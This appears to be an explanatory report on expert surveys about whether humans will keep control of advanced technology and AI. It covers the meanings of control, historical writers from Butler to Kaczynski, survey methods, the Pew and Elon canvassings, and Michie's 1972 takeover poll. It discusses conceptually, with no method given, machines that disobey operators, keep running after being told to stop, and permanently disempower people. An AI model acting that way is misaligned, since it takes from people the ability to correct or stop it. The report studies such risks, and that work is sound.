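# Expert opinion on whether humans will stay in control of advanced technology

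## What losing control of machines means, and what a survey can measure

In debates about technology, loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or reverse what a machine or automated system does. Since the 1970s, pollsters and researchers have asked the people who build and study computers whether this will happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Their methods have ranged from open invitations to technologists and polls of small groups of AI researchers to questionnaires for thousands of published authors. People now cite the results, often as single percentages, in arguments about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse.

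The question is whether people will still be able to overrule their machines, but survey organisers have used "control" to mean at least four different things. A person can reasonably be alarmed about one of them and not another.

One kind of control is a person's say over decisions that others make about them. If a bank's software turns down a loan and the applicant can neither find out why nor appeal, she has lost control over a decision that matters to her. The bank still controls the software, because its staff could rewrite it or switch it off at any time.

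Another form of losing control is society's dependence on systems that it cannot safely switch off. The machines may do exactly what their operators want, but nobody dares to switch them off because hospitals and the payment system would stop too. In 2006, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technologists about a scenario close to this.

A machine can also disobey, meaning that it acts against its operators' instructions. For example, it might keep working after they tell it to stop, or reach its goal by a method they ruled out. Disobedience can be trivial, since an operator who notices it and turns the machine off regains control within a minute.

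Finally, losing control can mean the permanent disempowerment of humanity, in which people as a whole lose the ability to shape their future. The AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers group this with extinction, in the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The phrase does not specify a cause, which could be disobedient machines, gradually increasing dependence on machines, or perfectly obedient machines controlled by a few people.

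Disempowerment would take away everyone's personal say, but people could also lose that say without being disempowered. Someone who expects courts never to control automated decisions effectively, and machines never to disobey in any serious way, should be pessimistic about personal say but put the chance of disempowerment by rogue machines near zero. Two surveys "about control" may therefore measure different things, and a rise in the percentage from one to the other may not reflect any change in opinion.

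### An old fear with several objects

The fear of losing control of machines is older than the computer, and the best-known writers to express it feared different things. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler feared that people were creating their own successors and already depended on them too much to stop. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and said that if this was impossible, people's servitude had already begun. The letter is hard to take as wholly serious, and Butler expected the new masters to be kind, since they would need people to feed and repair them much as people need their cattle. But it makes a real argument about dependence, which is that whether people control a machine depends on whether they could do without it.

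In 1951 Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, feared that machines might outthink people, who would then feel humbled as a species even if they could still cut the power. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the warning. This is an odd case for a survey because people would still lose something while keeping control in the ordinary sense.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, feared that machines would pursue a purpose their makers had stated badly, and would run too fast for anyone to stop them in time. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written the founding book of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He rejected the view that people can always step in because nothing comes out of a machine except what they put into it. He granted that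 people might eventually understand everything a machine does. But draughts-playing programs of the time could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning, and people might not fully understand how a fast machine reached its result until long after it had finished the job.

Wiener also saw that a working off switch is not enough. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel where his legs are. An operator who does not know what the machine is doing does not know when to press the button. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output. By the time he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted him. The factory carried out its instructions exactly, but they were not what the owner wanted. A respondent who thinks only of machines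 that rebel will leave this case out of the estimate, though Wiener considered it one of the main dangers.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good expressed his fear in a proviso: the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often drop the proviso, and also drop Good's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. For example, History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends its quotation just before the proviso. Depending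 on what is cut, Good can seem simply an enthusiast or simply an alarmist, though he thought the machine both necessary and dangerous.

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) used the title phrase as a label for every claim that technology is "somehow out of control by human agency". He called the idea "patently bizarre", at least on its surface, but thought it worth sorting out because people meant several things by it. Some meant that a whole society was gradually being absorbed into an expanding technical process, some meant that large systems seem to grow by themselves, and others meant that individuals are dwarfed by apparatus they need to survive. Winner himself worried more that people had lost the bearings they needed to judge and direct technology than that it had escaped.

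Winner noted that "out of control" is interesting only where somebody expected control to begin with. Two survey respondents who agree on all the facts can therefore give different answers if their expectations differed. He also traced how the meaning of "technology" grew, within about half a century, from the study of the industrial arts to nearly everything people make and do. Respondents asked whether "technology" will escape human control first have to decide what the word covers.

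The economist Seymour Melman had raised the main objection to Winner's approach, which is that talk of people in the grip of their weapons hides the officials who make the decisions. Melman argued that people may be captives, but only of other people. Winner admitted that this kind of criticism makes a great deal of sense, but he kept his approach because he thought the usual ways of discussing politics missed something.

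Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines would copy themselves and get out of control, perhaps after a single person or a small group released them. He also quotes at length a much bleaker passage on dependence by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, in which people cannot turn the machines off because doing so "would amount to suicide". Joy calls Kaczynski criminally insane but reluctantly sees some merit in this argument.

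Kaczynski also considered the case in which people keep control of the large systems. He wrote that a tiny elite would then hold that control and everyone else would be superfluous. This complicates any question about whether "humans" will stay in control, because the literal answer would be yes even though almost no one would have any control.

### Who answers

A survey starts from a sampling frame, the list from which the organisers choose whom to invite. For AI researchers, it might be everyone who published at certain conferences in a certain year. Even a well-run survey misses people outside the frame, such as engineers who do not publish or the civil servants who would have to order a shutdown. Some organisers have no fixed list and instead invite experts of their choosing, who can pass the invitation on. This report calls this method "canvassing", and the resulting percentages describe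 only the people who answered.

The response rate is the share of invited people who reply. If those who reply hold different views from those who don't, the survey has non-response bias. Readers are often right to worry about a low response rate, but a low rate alone does not make the results biased.

To judge a survey, readers need to know whether the people who replied differ from those who did not, and the response rate alone cannot settle that. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are worried about losing control and 700 are not. If 30 per cent of the worried researchers reply, because the subject matters to them, and 10 per cent of the others do, the organisers receive 90 worried answers and 70 unworried ones. The response rate is 16 per cent, and 56 per cent of respondents are worried, compared with 30 per cent of the full list. If only 5 per cent of each group replies,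 the response rate falls to 5 per cent, but the 15 worried and 35 unworried answers give the correct share of 30 per cent. (With so few answers, a real survey would also be subject to chance error, which is a separate problem.)

### What they answer

A framing effect is a change in answers that comes from the wording or format of a question and not from its substance. The effect can be large. On the neighbouring question of when machines will match people, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years within a single definition. A change of definition moves them much further. In a 2023 survey the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Many readers would have taken those for nearly the same event.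 (The review comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Language models drafted most of its text, and its human authors checked the claims and citations.)

Conditional questions begin with an "if". Asked how likely a disaster is if highly capable machines arrive, a respondent has to suppose that they do arrive, even if she doubts it. To get from her answer to the plain chance of disaster, one has to multiply:

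$$P(\text{disaster from such machines}) = P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{machines arrive}) \times P(\text{machines arrive})$$

If a respondent gives a 10 per cent chance of disaster should the machines arrive, and an even chance that they arrive this century, her overall estimate of disaster this century is 5 per cent. A journalist who reports the 10 per cent without the condition doubles her estimate. Conditional questions are still useful because they separate doubts about whether a machine is possible from doubts about whether it would be safe. Sarma and colleagues want more of them because a government can learn little from a probability alone about whether any particular policy would change it.

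Some survey organisers ask respondents whether they agree with a statement, and others ask for a probability. Both kinds of result are reported as percentages, but they measure different things. Suppose 100 people each see a 40 per cent chance that humans will lose control. Asked whether they agree that humans *will* lose control, all of them can reasonably say no, because each thinks the opposite more likely. Agreement is then zero, although the average probability is 40 per cent. Now suppose 40 people are certain that it will happen and 60 are certain that it will not. Agreement and the average probability are both 40 per cent. If the organisers change "will" to "could", nearly everyone in the first group may agree, and so might people who put the chance at one in a hundred.

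### One set of answers, two headlines

Even with a well-drawn list and a clear question, researchers still have to summarise the answers. Suppose five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 90 per cent. The median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted by size, is 5 per cent. The mean, which is the total divided by the number of answers, is 21.2 per cent (106 divided by 5).

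So one newspaper can report that the typical expert sees a 5 per cent risk, another can report that experts on average put the risk at 21 per cent, and both are accurate. One person's answer of 90 per cent contributes 18 of the mean's 21.2 points, and no one in the group gave an answer near the mean. If that person had said 20 per cent, the mean would have been 7.2 and the median would still have been 5.

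The median suits a reader who wants to know what an ordinary member of the group thinks. The mean suits someone who regards all five as equally likely to have the right estimate and has no other information; that person would end up at 21.2. Whether the 90 deserves equal weight depends on the person who gave it, who may have thought harder than the others or may have misread the question. Because people like round numbers, the median in a real survey can stay at 5 for years and then jump to 10 when a few respondents change their minds. It is safest to look at the whole spread of answers.

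### What the answers are evidence of

Expert opinion is good evidence of what informed people believe. For example, a decent survey can disprove the claim that no serious AI researcher worries about losing control. Sarma and colleagues add that experts know the technical work directly, that a large sample can show how opinions vary across a field, and that repeating a question can show how events change people's minds.

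The same answers are much weaker evidence of what will happen. People's beliefs are most accurate where they find out quickly and often whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. AI researchers have had no such practice with human-level machines, and Sarma and colleagues treat this missing track record as the most important limit on expert surveys of the subject. They also cite a finding that old predictions tended to place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made, though the data behind that finding are thin. The median estimate in the 2023 survey was 2047, compared with 2060 a year before. Respondents may have learned a lot in that year, but a 13-year shift means the earlier estimate was not firm.

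All of that concerns dates, which can eventually be checked. Questions about control are harder. A researcher who knows how to train a model has some idea of whether it will follow instructions, but much less idea of whether a government would dare to switch off a system that its hospitals run on, or who would be able to switch it off. The answers may also change the outcome, if alarming ones lead people to take precautions. And nobody can build up a track record of predicting permanent disempowerment, because it could happen only once. Each year without it does little to show whether 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent was the better estimate, since people who gave either figure would have expected the year to pass without it.

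## Open canvassings of technologists, 2006 to 2023

Elon University in North Carolina and the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research group in Washington, surveyed 742 internet specialists between November 2005 and April 2006. The survey included a prediction about technology slipping out of human control by 2020. Anderson and Rainie (2006) reported in *The Future of the Internet II* that 42 per cent of respondents agreed with the prediction, 54 per cent disagreed and 4 per cent did not answer.

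It is hard to say what the 42 per cent agreed to. "Slipping out of human control" is a loose paraphrase of a long prediction containing many claims, and respondents often accepted one claim while rejecting another.

The organisers recruited by email and word of mouth. For an earlier survey, they had searched documents from 1990 to 1995 for people with a long record of thinking about the internet. They invited about 200 of these people and encouraged them to bring in others, and 304 people took part. The organisers sent the new questionnaire to all 304 and asked them to pass it on. They also invited active members of bodies such as the Internet Society and ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, and some respondents came from Pew's own mailing list.

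More than half of those who replied had been online before 1993, and about a quarter lived and worked outside North America. The web edition, Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II*, also gives their main areas of interest: 19 per cent were research scientists, 12 per cent business people, 11 per cent technology developers and administrators, and 10 per cent authors and journalists, while 29 per cent chose "other" or skipped the question. The respondents had built, studied or written about the internet, but the organisers did not specifically seek out AI researchers. Because the sample was not random, Anderson and Rainie give no margin of error.

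### A prediction in five parts

Respondents ticked "agree" or "disagree" and could then explain their answer in writing. The prediction was that by 2020 "intelligent agents and distributed control" would completely remove direct human input from "some key activities such as surveillance, security and tracking systems". An intelligent agent, in the language of the time, was a program that could sense its surroundings and adapt to them. Distributed control meant running things like power grids and traffic signals remotely. "Technology beyond our control" would then create dangers and dependencies that people would not recognise "until it is impossible to reverse them". The prediction ended with the claim that the world was on a "J-curve" of ever faster change.

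That statement makes at least five claims: people drop out of some key activities, uncontrolled technology creates dangers, nobody notices in time, nobody can undo the damage, and change keeps accelerating. If a respondent gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is only $0.8^5$, or about 33 per cent. She should therefore tick "disagree" even though she finds each step likely.

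The organisers deliberately bundled the claims, writing seven such scenarios "in a way to provoke responses and conversation". Neither Pew nor Elon meant them as forecasts. Anderson and Rainie acknowledge that, as a result, many people gave a qualified "agree" or "disagree" and used the comment box to argue with the wording.

The written answers contain distinctions that the tick-box did not record. Mark Gaved of the Open University agreed but added that this was no doomsday scenario. Glenn Ricart, a trustee of the Internet Society, expected almost complete automation of surveillance and security, with accidents that might kill people, but did not think any of it would be irreversible. Arent Greve of the Norwegian School of Economics, though not asked for a probability, guessed that there was about a 30 per cent chance such systems would develop. If he ticked the outcome he thought likelier,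 he was counted in the same 54 per cent as anyone who thought the idea absurd.

Anderson and Rainie summarise the results as showing that most respondents expected humans to remain in charge of technology until 2020. The 54 per cent does not quite support that, because a person could reject the prediction over the word "impossible" alone. Nor does the 42 per cent show how many expected machines to escape human control. Elon University's *Future of Internet II news release* (2006) reduced the scenario to whether autonomous machines would "leave people out of the loop", a much milder idea that many who disagreed with the full text could have accepted.

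Reporters also shortened the statement. According to the trade-press article *Internet Visionaries*, 42 per cent agreed that dangers and dependencies would outgrow people's ability to stay in charge of technology. That version leaves out the limit to "some key activities" and the idea that people would notice too late. Lee Rainie, the Pew project's director, told the same publication that the verdict was "very split" and that he wanted the study to start a conversation, not end one. He had designed the study for that purpose, and the comments are more useful than the percentages.

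### Who leaned which way, and why

Engineers and computer scientists were prominent among those who disagreed, and many objected specifically to the phrase "impossible to reverse". Many sociologists, government workers and network policy makers thought that parts of the scenario deserved serious discussion. Pew Research Center describes this split from the written answers and gives no count by occupation, so it is only an impression. It is plausible, because people who build a system know how to shut it off, while civil servants may better understand why nobody will do so.

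Fred Baker, who chaired the board of the Internet Society, gave the simplest version of the engineers' view when he wrote that until a computer can prevent people from pulling its power plug, "it will never be completely out of control". This is a good answer to the fear of a machine that disobeys, at least while the machine is in one place and somebody knows that it needs stopping. Wiener had already explained in 1960 why people might not know that a machine needs stopping.

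Being able to unplug a machine is not much help once people depend on it. Pekka Nikander, of the telecoms company Ericsson, argued like Baker that no technical change is irreversible while humans control the police and other armed power. But he added that the reversal might come as a social and economic collapse. If people can undo a technology only by wrecking the society that uses it, most of them would call it irreversible for practical purposes. Gwynne Kostin, who worked on web communications for the US Department of Homeland Security, gave an example of dependence from Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Somebody had proposed a data standard for emergency deployments in places that had no electricity or internet access and whose equipment was under water. She thought non-technical backups would matter more and more, even as people kept forgetting them.

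David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trusted society's ability to regulate machines more than its ability to switch them off. He expected software agents and embedded computers to be everywhere, helpful and sometimes a nuisance, but thought people would still be able to regulate them. His confidence depends on institutions acting in time, and technical expertise alone does not make someone a good judge of whether they will. Sean Mead, an internet consultant, thought early damage would prompt safeguards, much as germs provoke an immune response. This works if people can survive the first failure and see enough of it to learn from it.

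Robert Shaw, who advised the International Telecommunication Union on internet policy, wrote that even in the "primitive" networks of 2006, people understood little about how complex systems behave or how one failure might set off others. He doubted that anybody was learning fast enough, and said the desire to install the technology was growing faster than the science of its dependencies. The writer Howard Rheingold said power grids were already too complex to control predictably at all times, so sections occasionally failed catastrophically. He expected far more complex and interconnected systems within 15 years.

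Rheingold's example of a blackout supports part of the scenario, because it shows that people can run a system without being able to predict it. It counts against another part, because engineers normally get the power back on, often within hours, so the failure is dangerous but not permanent. Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University offered the replacement of telephone operators by automatic exchanges as a counterexample to the whole idea, since in his view it had not led to "dangers and dependencies". He was surely right about the dangers, but he dismissed the dependencies too quickly. A modern city does depend on automatic exchanges and could not go back to operators with switchboards. That dependence is tolerable because the exchanges usually work and engineers can repair them when they do not.

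Some respondents thought that talk of "control" left out who has it. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, wrote that people always have control but often choose to give it up. Her example was the airline agent who says the computer won't allow something. Somebody programmed the computer to limit what the agent could override, so the airline still controls the booking even though the agent and the passenger don't. Estabrook added that she could just as well have ticked "agree", because people do seem willing to hand control to systems, and lawmakers and courts had allowed surveillance that she considered dangerous. Her argument resembles Melman's reply to Winner, that people who seem captive to machines are really under the control of other people.

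Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group in Washington, called the scenario the greatest challenge of the early century. He wrote that people were building "architectures of surveillance over which we will lose control". His "we" seems to mean the public. A government that watches its citizens through such a system may fully control it, so Rotenberg could be right even if no machine escapes human control. Amos Davidowitz of the Institute of World Affairs similarly worried about malicious providers and data-mining software.

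Paul Saffo, director of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California, had a larger fear. He thought the question overdramatic but the trend correct, and expected that some time after 2020 machines would become intelligent, evolve rapidly and end up "treating us as pets". Butler had imagined equally considerate masters in his letter of 1863. This is a fear of disempowerment, because a pet may live comfortably but makes no important decisions about its life. Saffo's prediction also falls outside the period that the survey covered.

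Others were enthusiastic, including Rob Atkinson, president of a technology think tank. He wanted as many autonomous agents and as steep a J-curve as possible, arguing that automation raises living standards and frees people from drudgery. Seth Finkelstein, a programmer, dismissed the scenario as an "AI bogeyman" that is always around 20 years away. Sarma and colleagues later described the same habit in forecasts of human-level AI, which is a reason to distrust the dates but does not show that the danger is imaginary.

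Rainie told the trade press that some of the most pessimistic people were among the most accomplished technologists. This fits poorly with his own report, in which the most dismissive answers came mostly from people who wrote code and ran the network. The article that carried his remark then quoted Anthony Rutkowski of the internet company VeriSign, who considered it "fairly clueless" to call autonomous technology a problem at all.

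### Scoring the prediction

Unlike most forecasts about losing control, the 2006 prediction was for a date that has now passed, so parts of it can be marked right or wrong.

The claim about human input is partly right. By 2020, cameras read number plates and software matched faces without anyone watching the screen, and banks' computers approved or refused card payments instantly. People no longer made the individual decisions in narrow tasks like these, but they were still involved in surveillance and security as a whole, where officers chose whom to stop and officials chose what to buy. Anyone scoring the claim must decide whether "completely" applies to the task or to the whole activity.

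Whether the prediction that technology "beyond our control" would create dangers and dependencies had come true by 2020 depends on what control means. If it means obedience, the prediction was wrong, since no automated system in 2020 was preventing its operators from shutting it off. If it means being able to do without the system, the prediction was right, but the forecaster deserves little credit because people had arguably lost that ability by 2006, as Rheingold's example of the power grid shows.

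At least one strong case supports the claim that people would recognise the dangers too late. Boeing fitted its 737 MAX airliner with software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and left that software out of the pilots' manuals. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft around the world, and American regulators cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after changes to the software and to pilot training. People recognised this danger only after many deaths, but they could still reverse it. Surveillance is evidence against the claim, because Rotenberg and others had described the danger 14 years in advance.

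At the end of 2020, Elon revisited eight predictions from four of its canvassings and interviewed nine of the experts again. Experts with updated views thought that people had vastly underappreciated the internet's effect on human intelligence and emotions (Elon University, 2020). This is also evidence of late recognition, but the harm has more to do with how people spend their time online than with automated control.

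Whether a dependency is "impossible to reverse" can hardly be scored, because somebody would have to try seriously to end it and fail. Around 2020 several attempts to limit face recognition had some success. San Francisco banned its city departments from using it in 2019, and in June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each said that they would not sell it to American police, in Amazon's case for a year. These steps were limited and the technology remained in use, but they show that people did refuse a surveillance system already on the market.

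This part of the prediction is also hard to disprove. If people recognise a danger only once it is irreversible, then an observer who sees nothing irreversible in 2020 has not shown the prediction to be wrong. The wording gives a date for the removal of human input but does not clearly give one for the moment of recognition, so someone who ticked "agree" could still be waiting for that moment.

The J-curve cannot be scored because the organisers did not say what was supposed to accelerate. Pew's report mentions two opposing views. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book on the subject several respondents had in mind, expected technical change to speed up until it broke the pattern of human history, while the physicists Theodore Modis and Jonathan Huebner argued that innovation was already declining. Without an agreed measure, neither view can be shown to be wrong.

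The scenario as a whole did not come true by 2020, so the 54 per cent have the stronger case. But it combined five claims and would fail if any one of them did, so its failure was easy to predict. That failure doesn't show that Baker was right about the power plug or that Clark was right to trust regulation. Narrower forecasts are easier to judge. Michael Dahan, a professor at Sapir Academic College in Israel, was plainly wrong to predict that every newborn in the industrialised countries would receive an implanted radio chip before 2020.

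### Better off by 2030

Pew and Elon kept canvassing experts about digital life nearly every year. In the summer of 2018 they invited more than 10,000 experts and members of the interested public, and 979 responded to a question about AI. Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, reported that 63 per cent expected most people to be better off in 2030 and 37 per cent did not. These percentages add up to 100, so they evidently exclude a further 25 respondents who picked neither answer (Pew Research Center, *About this canvassing of experts*, 2018).

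The question combined control with welfare. In one option, AI would "enhance human capacities and empower them" and most people would be better off most of the time. In the other, AI would "lessen human autonomy and agency to such an extent" that most people would not be better off.

This leaves no place for someone who expects people to lose autonomy but be better off, or to keep it but be worse off for another reason. Both views are reasonable. Kostas Alexandridis, who writes on simulated societies of software agents, expected people to sacrifice independence for convenience, which is a kind of benefit. The futurist Amy Webb warned that AI would eventually put many people permanently out of work, which could leave them poorer even if no machine made their choices for them.

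So the 37 and 63 per cent figures don't measure how many experts expected people to lose control or how many felt safe about it. Most respondents, including optimists, were concerned about what AI would do to "the essential elements of being human". Anderson and colleagues grouped these concerns and listed individuals' loss of control over their own lives first. Greg Shannon, a computer security scientist at Carnegie Mellon, thought that better outcomes would outnumber worse ones by four to one, with a long-term ratio of two to one. He also expected some people to surrender their agency to AI in games, work and community, and compared this to the opioid crisis.

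The headline of Kelleher (2018), *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, changed "not better off" to "worse". The 37 per cent included anyone who expected life in 2030 to be about as good as in 2018, and the survey did not separate them from those who expected decline. VentureBeat accurately reported that 37 per cent believed most people "won't be better off".

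### Easily in control by 2035

In the summer of 2022 the organisers first asked about control by itself. They again invited more than 10,000 people, and 540 responded. They asked whether, by 2035, smart machines and AI systems would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reported that 56 per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes. All of them answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

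Because of how that question is worded, a respondent could answer no without imagining any machine that disobeys its owner. "Designed" makes it a question about what companies and governments will choose to build. "Easily" rules out a system that a person can overrule only after an hour on the phone to a call centre. "Most" allows many exceptions, and "relevant to their lives" points to decisions about loans, jobs and medical treatment.

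Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* describes the 44 per cent inconsistently. The main text says they agreed that systems *will* allow easy control, but the section on method describes them as those who "hope or expect" it, so it is impossible to tell how many were only hoping.

Stephen Downes, a specialist in digital technologies at the National Research Council of Canada, published his whole reply on his blog as *The Future of Human Agency*. He began by noting that the question could be asking whether technology that leaves people in control is possible, whether some such technology will exist, or whether most technology will be like that. He was sure that it would exist but not at all sure that people would be using it.

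Downes illustrated the difference with a home thermostat that might set the temperature by the owner's health, the weather and the price of energy. The owner would expect to be able to overrule it, but a tenant might not have that right, because of the landlord rather than the thermostat. If a lender's software refuses credit, Downes saw no reason why the applicant should be able to override the decision, since it was never hers to make. Even where people do make the final choice, somebody else may have chosen the options. A shop can use AI to decide which goods and prices each customer sees, and a coffee maker might accept only approved containers.

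Downes concluded that by 2035 the decisions that need or allow human input might be "vanishingly few", because companies have no incentive to offer control. He also said the pilots of the 737 MAX had no way to counteract an automated system. That overstates it, since the cockpit had switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail, though such switches are not much use to a pilot who does not know what is going wrong.

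Many who answered "no" shared Downes's view of incentives. They wrote that powerful companies and governments gain little from giving individuals more say, that people prefer convenience, and that the systems are too complex for users to direct. Paul Jones, an information scientist at the University of North Carolina, observed that people can override a search engine's defaults but hardly ever do. Respondents who answered "yes" trusted regulation, better design and competition, arguing that firms have to please customers who want control. The two groups had much the same technology in mind and disagreed mostly about business and politics.

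J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University wrote that society in 2035, as in 2022, would be asking "which humans are in control", and whether anyone would hold them to account, rather than whether humans are in control. A civil liberties director made a similar point in Elon University's *Anonymous Responses* (2023). This respondent did not expect machines to be making the important decisions without human control in 2035, but doubted that the people affected would fully control the process.

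Another anonymous respondent, who worked on public policy at an AI organisation, argued that people might keep control but gain very little from it. The respondent compared this to a hospital, where the patient decides, but doctors generate the options from knowledge she lacks, and society has settled which of them she can afford. If a machine's advice is nearly always good, and insurers refuse to cover anyone who departs from it, she is formally free to decide but has hardly any reason to use that freedom. This respondent would be hard to count in a survey, because the answer to the question as worded might well be yes.

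### Why 42 and 56 per cent are not a trend

The questions in 2006 and 2023 were too different for the increase from 42 to 56 per cent to be evidence of growing alarm.

| Canvassing | Respondents | What they had to judge | Gloomier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 742 | Whether, by 2020, technology beyond control will create dangers that people notice too late to reverse | 42% agreed |
| 2018 | 979 | Whether, by 2030, AI will leave most people better off, or reduce their autonomy so much that it will not | 37% chose "not better off" |
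| 2022 | 540 | Whether, by 2035, systems will let people easily control most technology-aided decisions in their lives | 56% said no |

The same engineer could disagree in 2006 because every machine has an off switch, and answer no in 2022 because manufacturers bury the settings. Her answers would contribute to the apparent rise even though she hadn't changed her mind. The 37 per cent in between can't be counted as a dip either, because that question was mainly about whether people would be better off.

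The groups of respondents also differed. In 2022, only 7 per cent of those who named their main interest were technology developers or administrators, while 37 per cent were professors or teachers. If people who build systems are still the most confident about controlling them, a group with fewer of them will seem more pessimistic. The published figures are not enough to check this, because the categories changed between surveys and nearly 200 of the 540 respondents in 2022 did not name a field.

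A few people answered on both occasions, and their responses show how much depends on the question asked. Rotenberg, who was alarmed in 2006, expected in 2023 that people would keep control. He predicted laws that would set high standards for human oversight, with authorities shutting down systems that failed to comply. Alejandro Pisanty, a longtime leader in the Internet Society, made fun of the 2006 scenario by proposing that engineers put hydraulic steering back into aircraft. In 2023 he expected business and government to fight over control and leave citizens "very little chance to influence choices". Barry Chudakov, a consultant, called the phrase "technology beyond our control" an alarmist construct in 2006. In 2023 he compared the relationship between people and machines to an argument in which one side shouts and the other smiles smugly.

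They may have changed their minds in 16 years. But even if Pisanty did not, his two answers are compatible, because he could think it quite likely that machines would escape his own control and still think it silly to expect them to escape everyone's control.

### The later Elon canvassings

Elon has run the canvassings without Pew since their partnership ended in 2023, and has asked less about machines and more about the people who use them. In January 2025 it asked more than 300 experts how AI would change 12 human traits and capacities by 2035. According to Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025), the experts expected mostly negative change in nine of the twelve, including people's "sense of agency". A sense of agency is a feeling, so it may not match people's actual control. They may feel in charge of choices that a machine has narrowed for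 them, or feel helpless while they still have every legal right to object.

The next canvassing ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The organisers invited more than 4,000 experts, and 386 answered at least part of it. Anderson and Rainie (2026) report in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* that 82 per cent thought AI would play a significantly larger role in people's lives and key social systems within ten years. Once this had happened, 56 per cent said, AI would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions, and another 24 per cent said nearly half.

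The 56 per cent matches the 2023 figure by coincidence. "Influence, guide or control" covers everything from a film recommendation to an order that nobody can appeal, so a respondent who expected a great deal of influence but no control could give the same answer as one who expected machines to rule. The figure would have been much more useful if the organisers had asked about influence and control separately.

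In their essays, respondents nevertheless worried most about the loss of human agency. They described systems that sort job applicants and loan requests in ways nobody can inspect, and people who defer to a machine's answer because it sounds confident. Roger Spitz, one of the essayists, saw the real danger in "superstupidity", meaning people's reliance on systems they do not understand. Many respondents thought that most people would accept all this passively. A third of respondents thought that people would be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI systems, 31 per cent expected the reverse, and 33 per cent expected equal amounts of each.

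Language models also created a problem for this canvassing that the 2006 organisers never had to consider, because the method's main product is people's reasons in their own words. Of the 197 essay writers who answered a question about it, 26 per cent had used a language model for at least some of the writing, and 7 per cent said that it had made a significant difference. About three quarters said that the whole essay was their own work. Anderson and Rainie also used language models to help find the broad themes in the answers.

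Elon News Network's *Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (2026) summarised the experts' message as a warning that the biggest risk is people slowly losing control, rather than sudden disaster. The essays do dwell on gradual loss of control, but the organisers had asked how people would cope with AI in everyday life, so a respondent who considered sudden disaster more dangerous had little reason to say so.

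## Small polls of AI researchers, 1972 to 2016

In 1972 Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field. One of his questions was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports that about half of those who answered this question called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

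Michie's poll is good evidence that worry about machines taking over is not new among people who build them, but poor evidence of how worried they were. Michie did not say how many of the 67 answered the question, and his three words are hard to turn into probabilities. One person might call a 2 per cent chance of losing everything "substantial", while another might save the word for 40 per cent. The word "ultimate" is also unclear, since it could mean any date.

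It was long unclear whether Michie had run the poll himself, as AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* noted. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, showed from archives that he had. Michie first tried the questionnaire in June 1972 at a conference at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, where ten men from computing and related industries met to discuss the social effects of their work. He gave them one copy for the first day and another for the last, presumably to see whether the discussion changed their minds. He then sent the same questions to the 67.

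The men at Villa Serbelloni distinguished between several dangers that the word "takeover" lumps together. They listed "loss of freedom through transfer of decision-taking from people to machines" separately from "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems". They also feared that political megalomaniacs would use the machines, which requires the machines to obey. Michie wrote that city dwellers might come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control any longer, and suggested audits of computer programs as one remedy. Someone who shared that worry could still have called the risk of a takeover negligible.

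Powell criticises the whole approach. Michie invited mostly friends and colleagues, and the villa's director thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Richard Gregory, a psychologist whose paper had set the conference's themes, held that the social consequences of intelligent machines were moral matters and so could not be quantified. His objection is strongest against Michie's question about whether human culture would be "enhanced" or would "atrophy", because the answer depends on what one values in a culture. Most respondents expected it to be enhanced. The objection is weaker against the question of whether machines will take over, which is a question of fact, however hard to answer.

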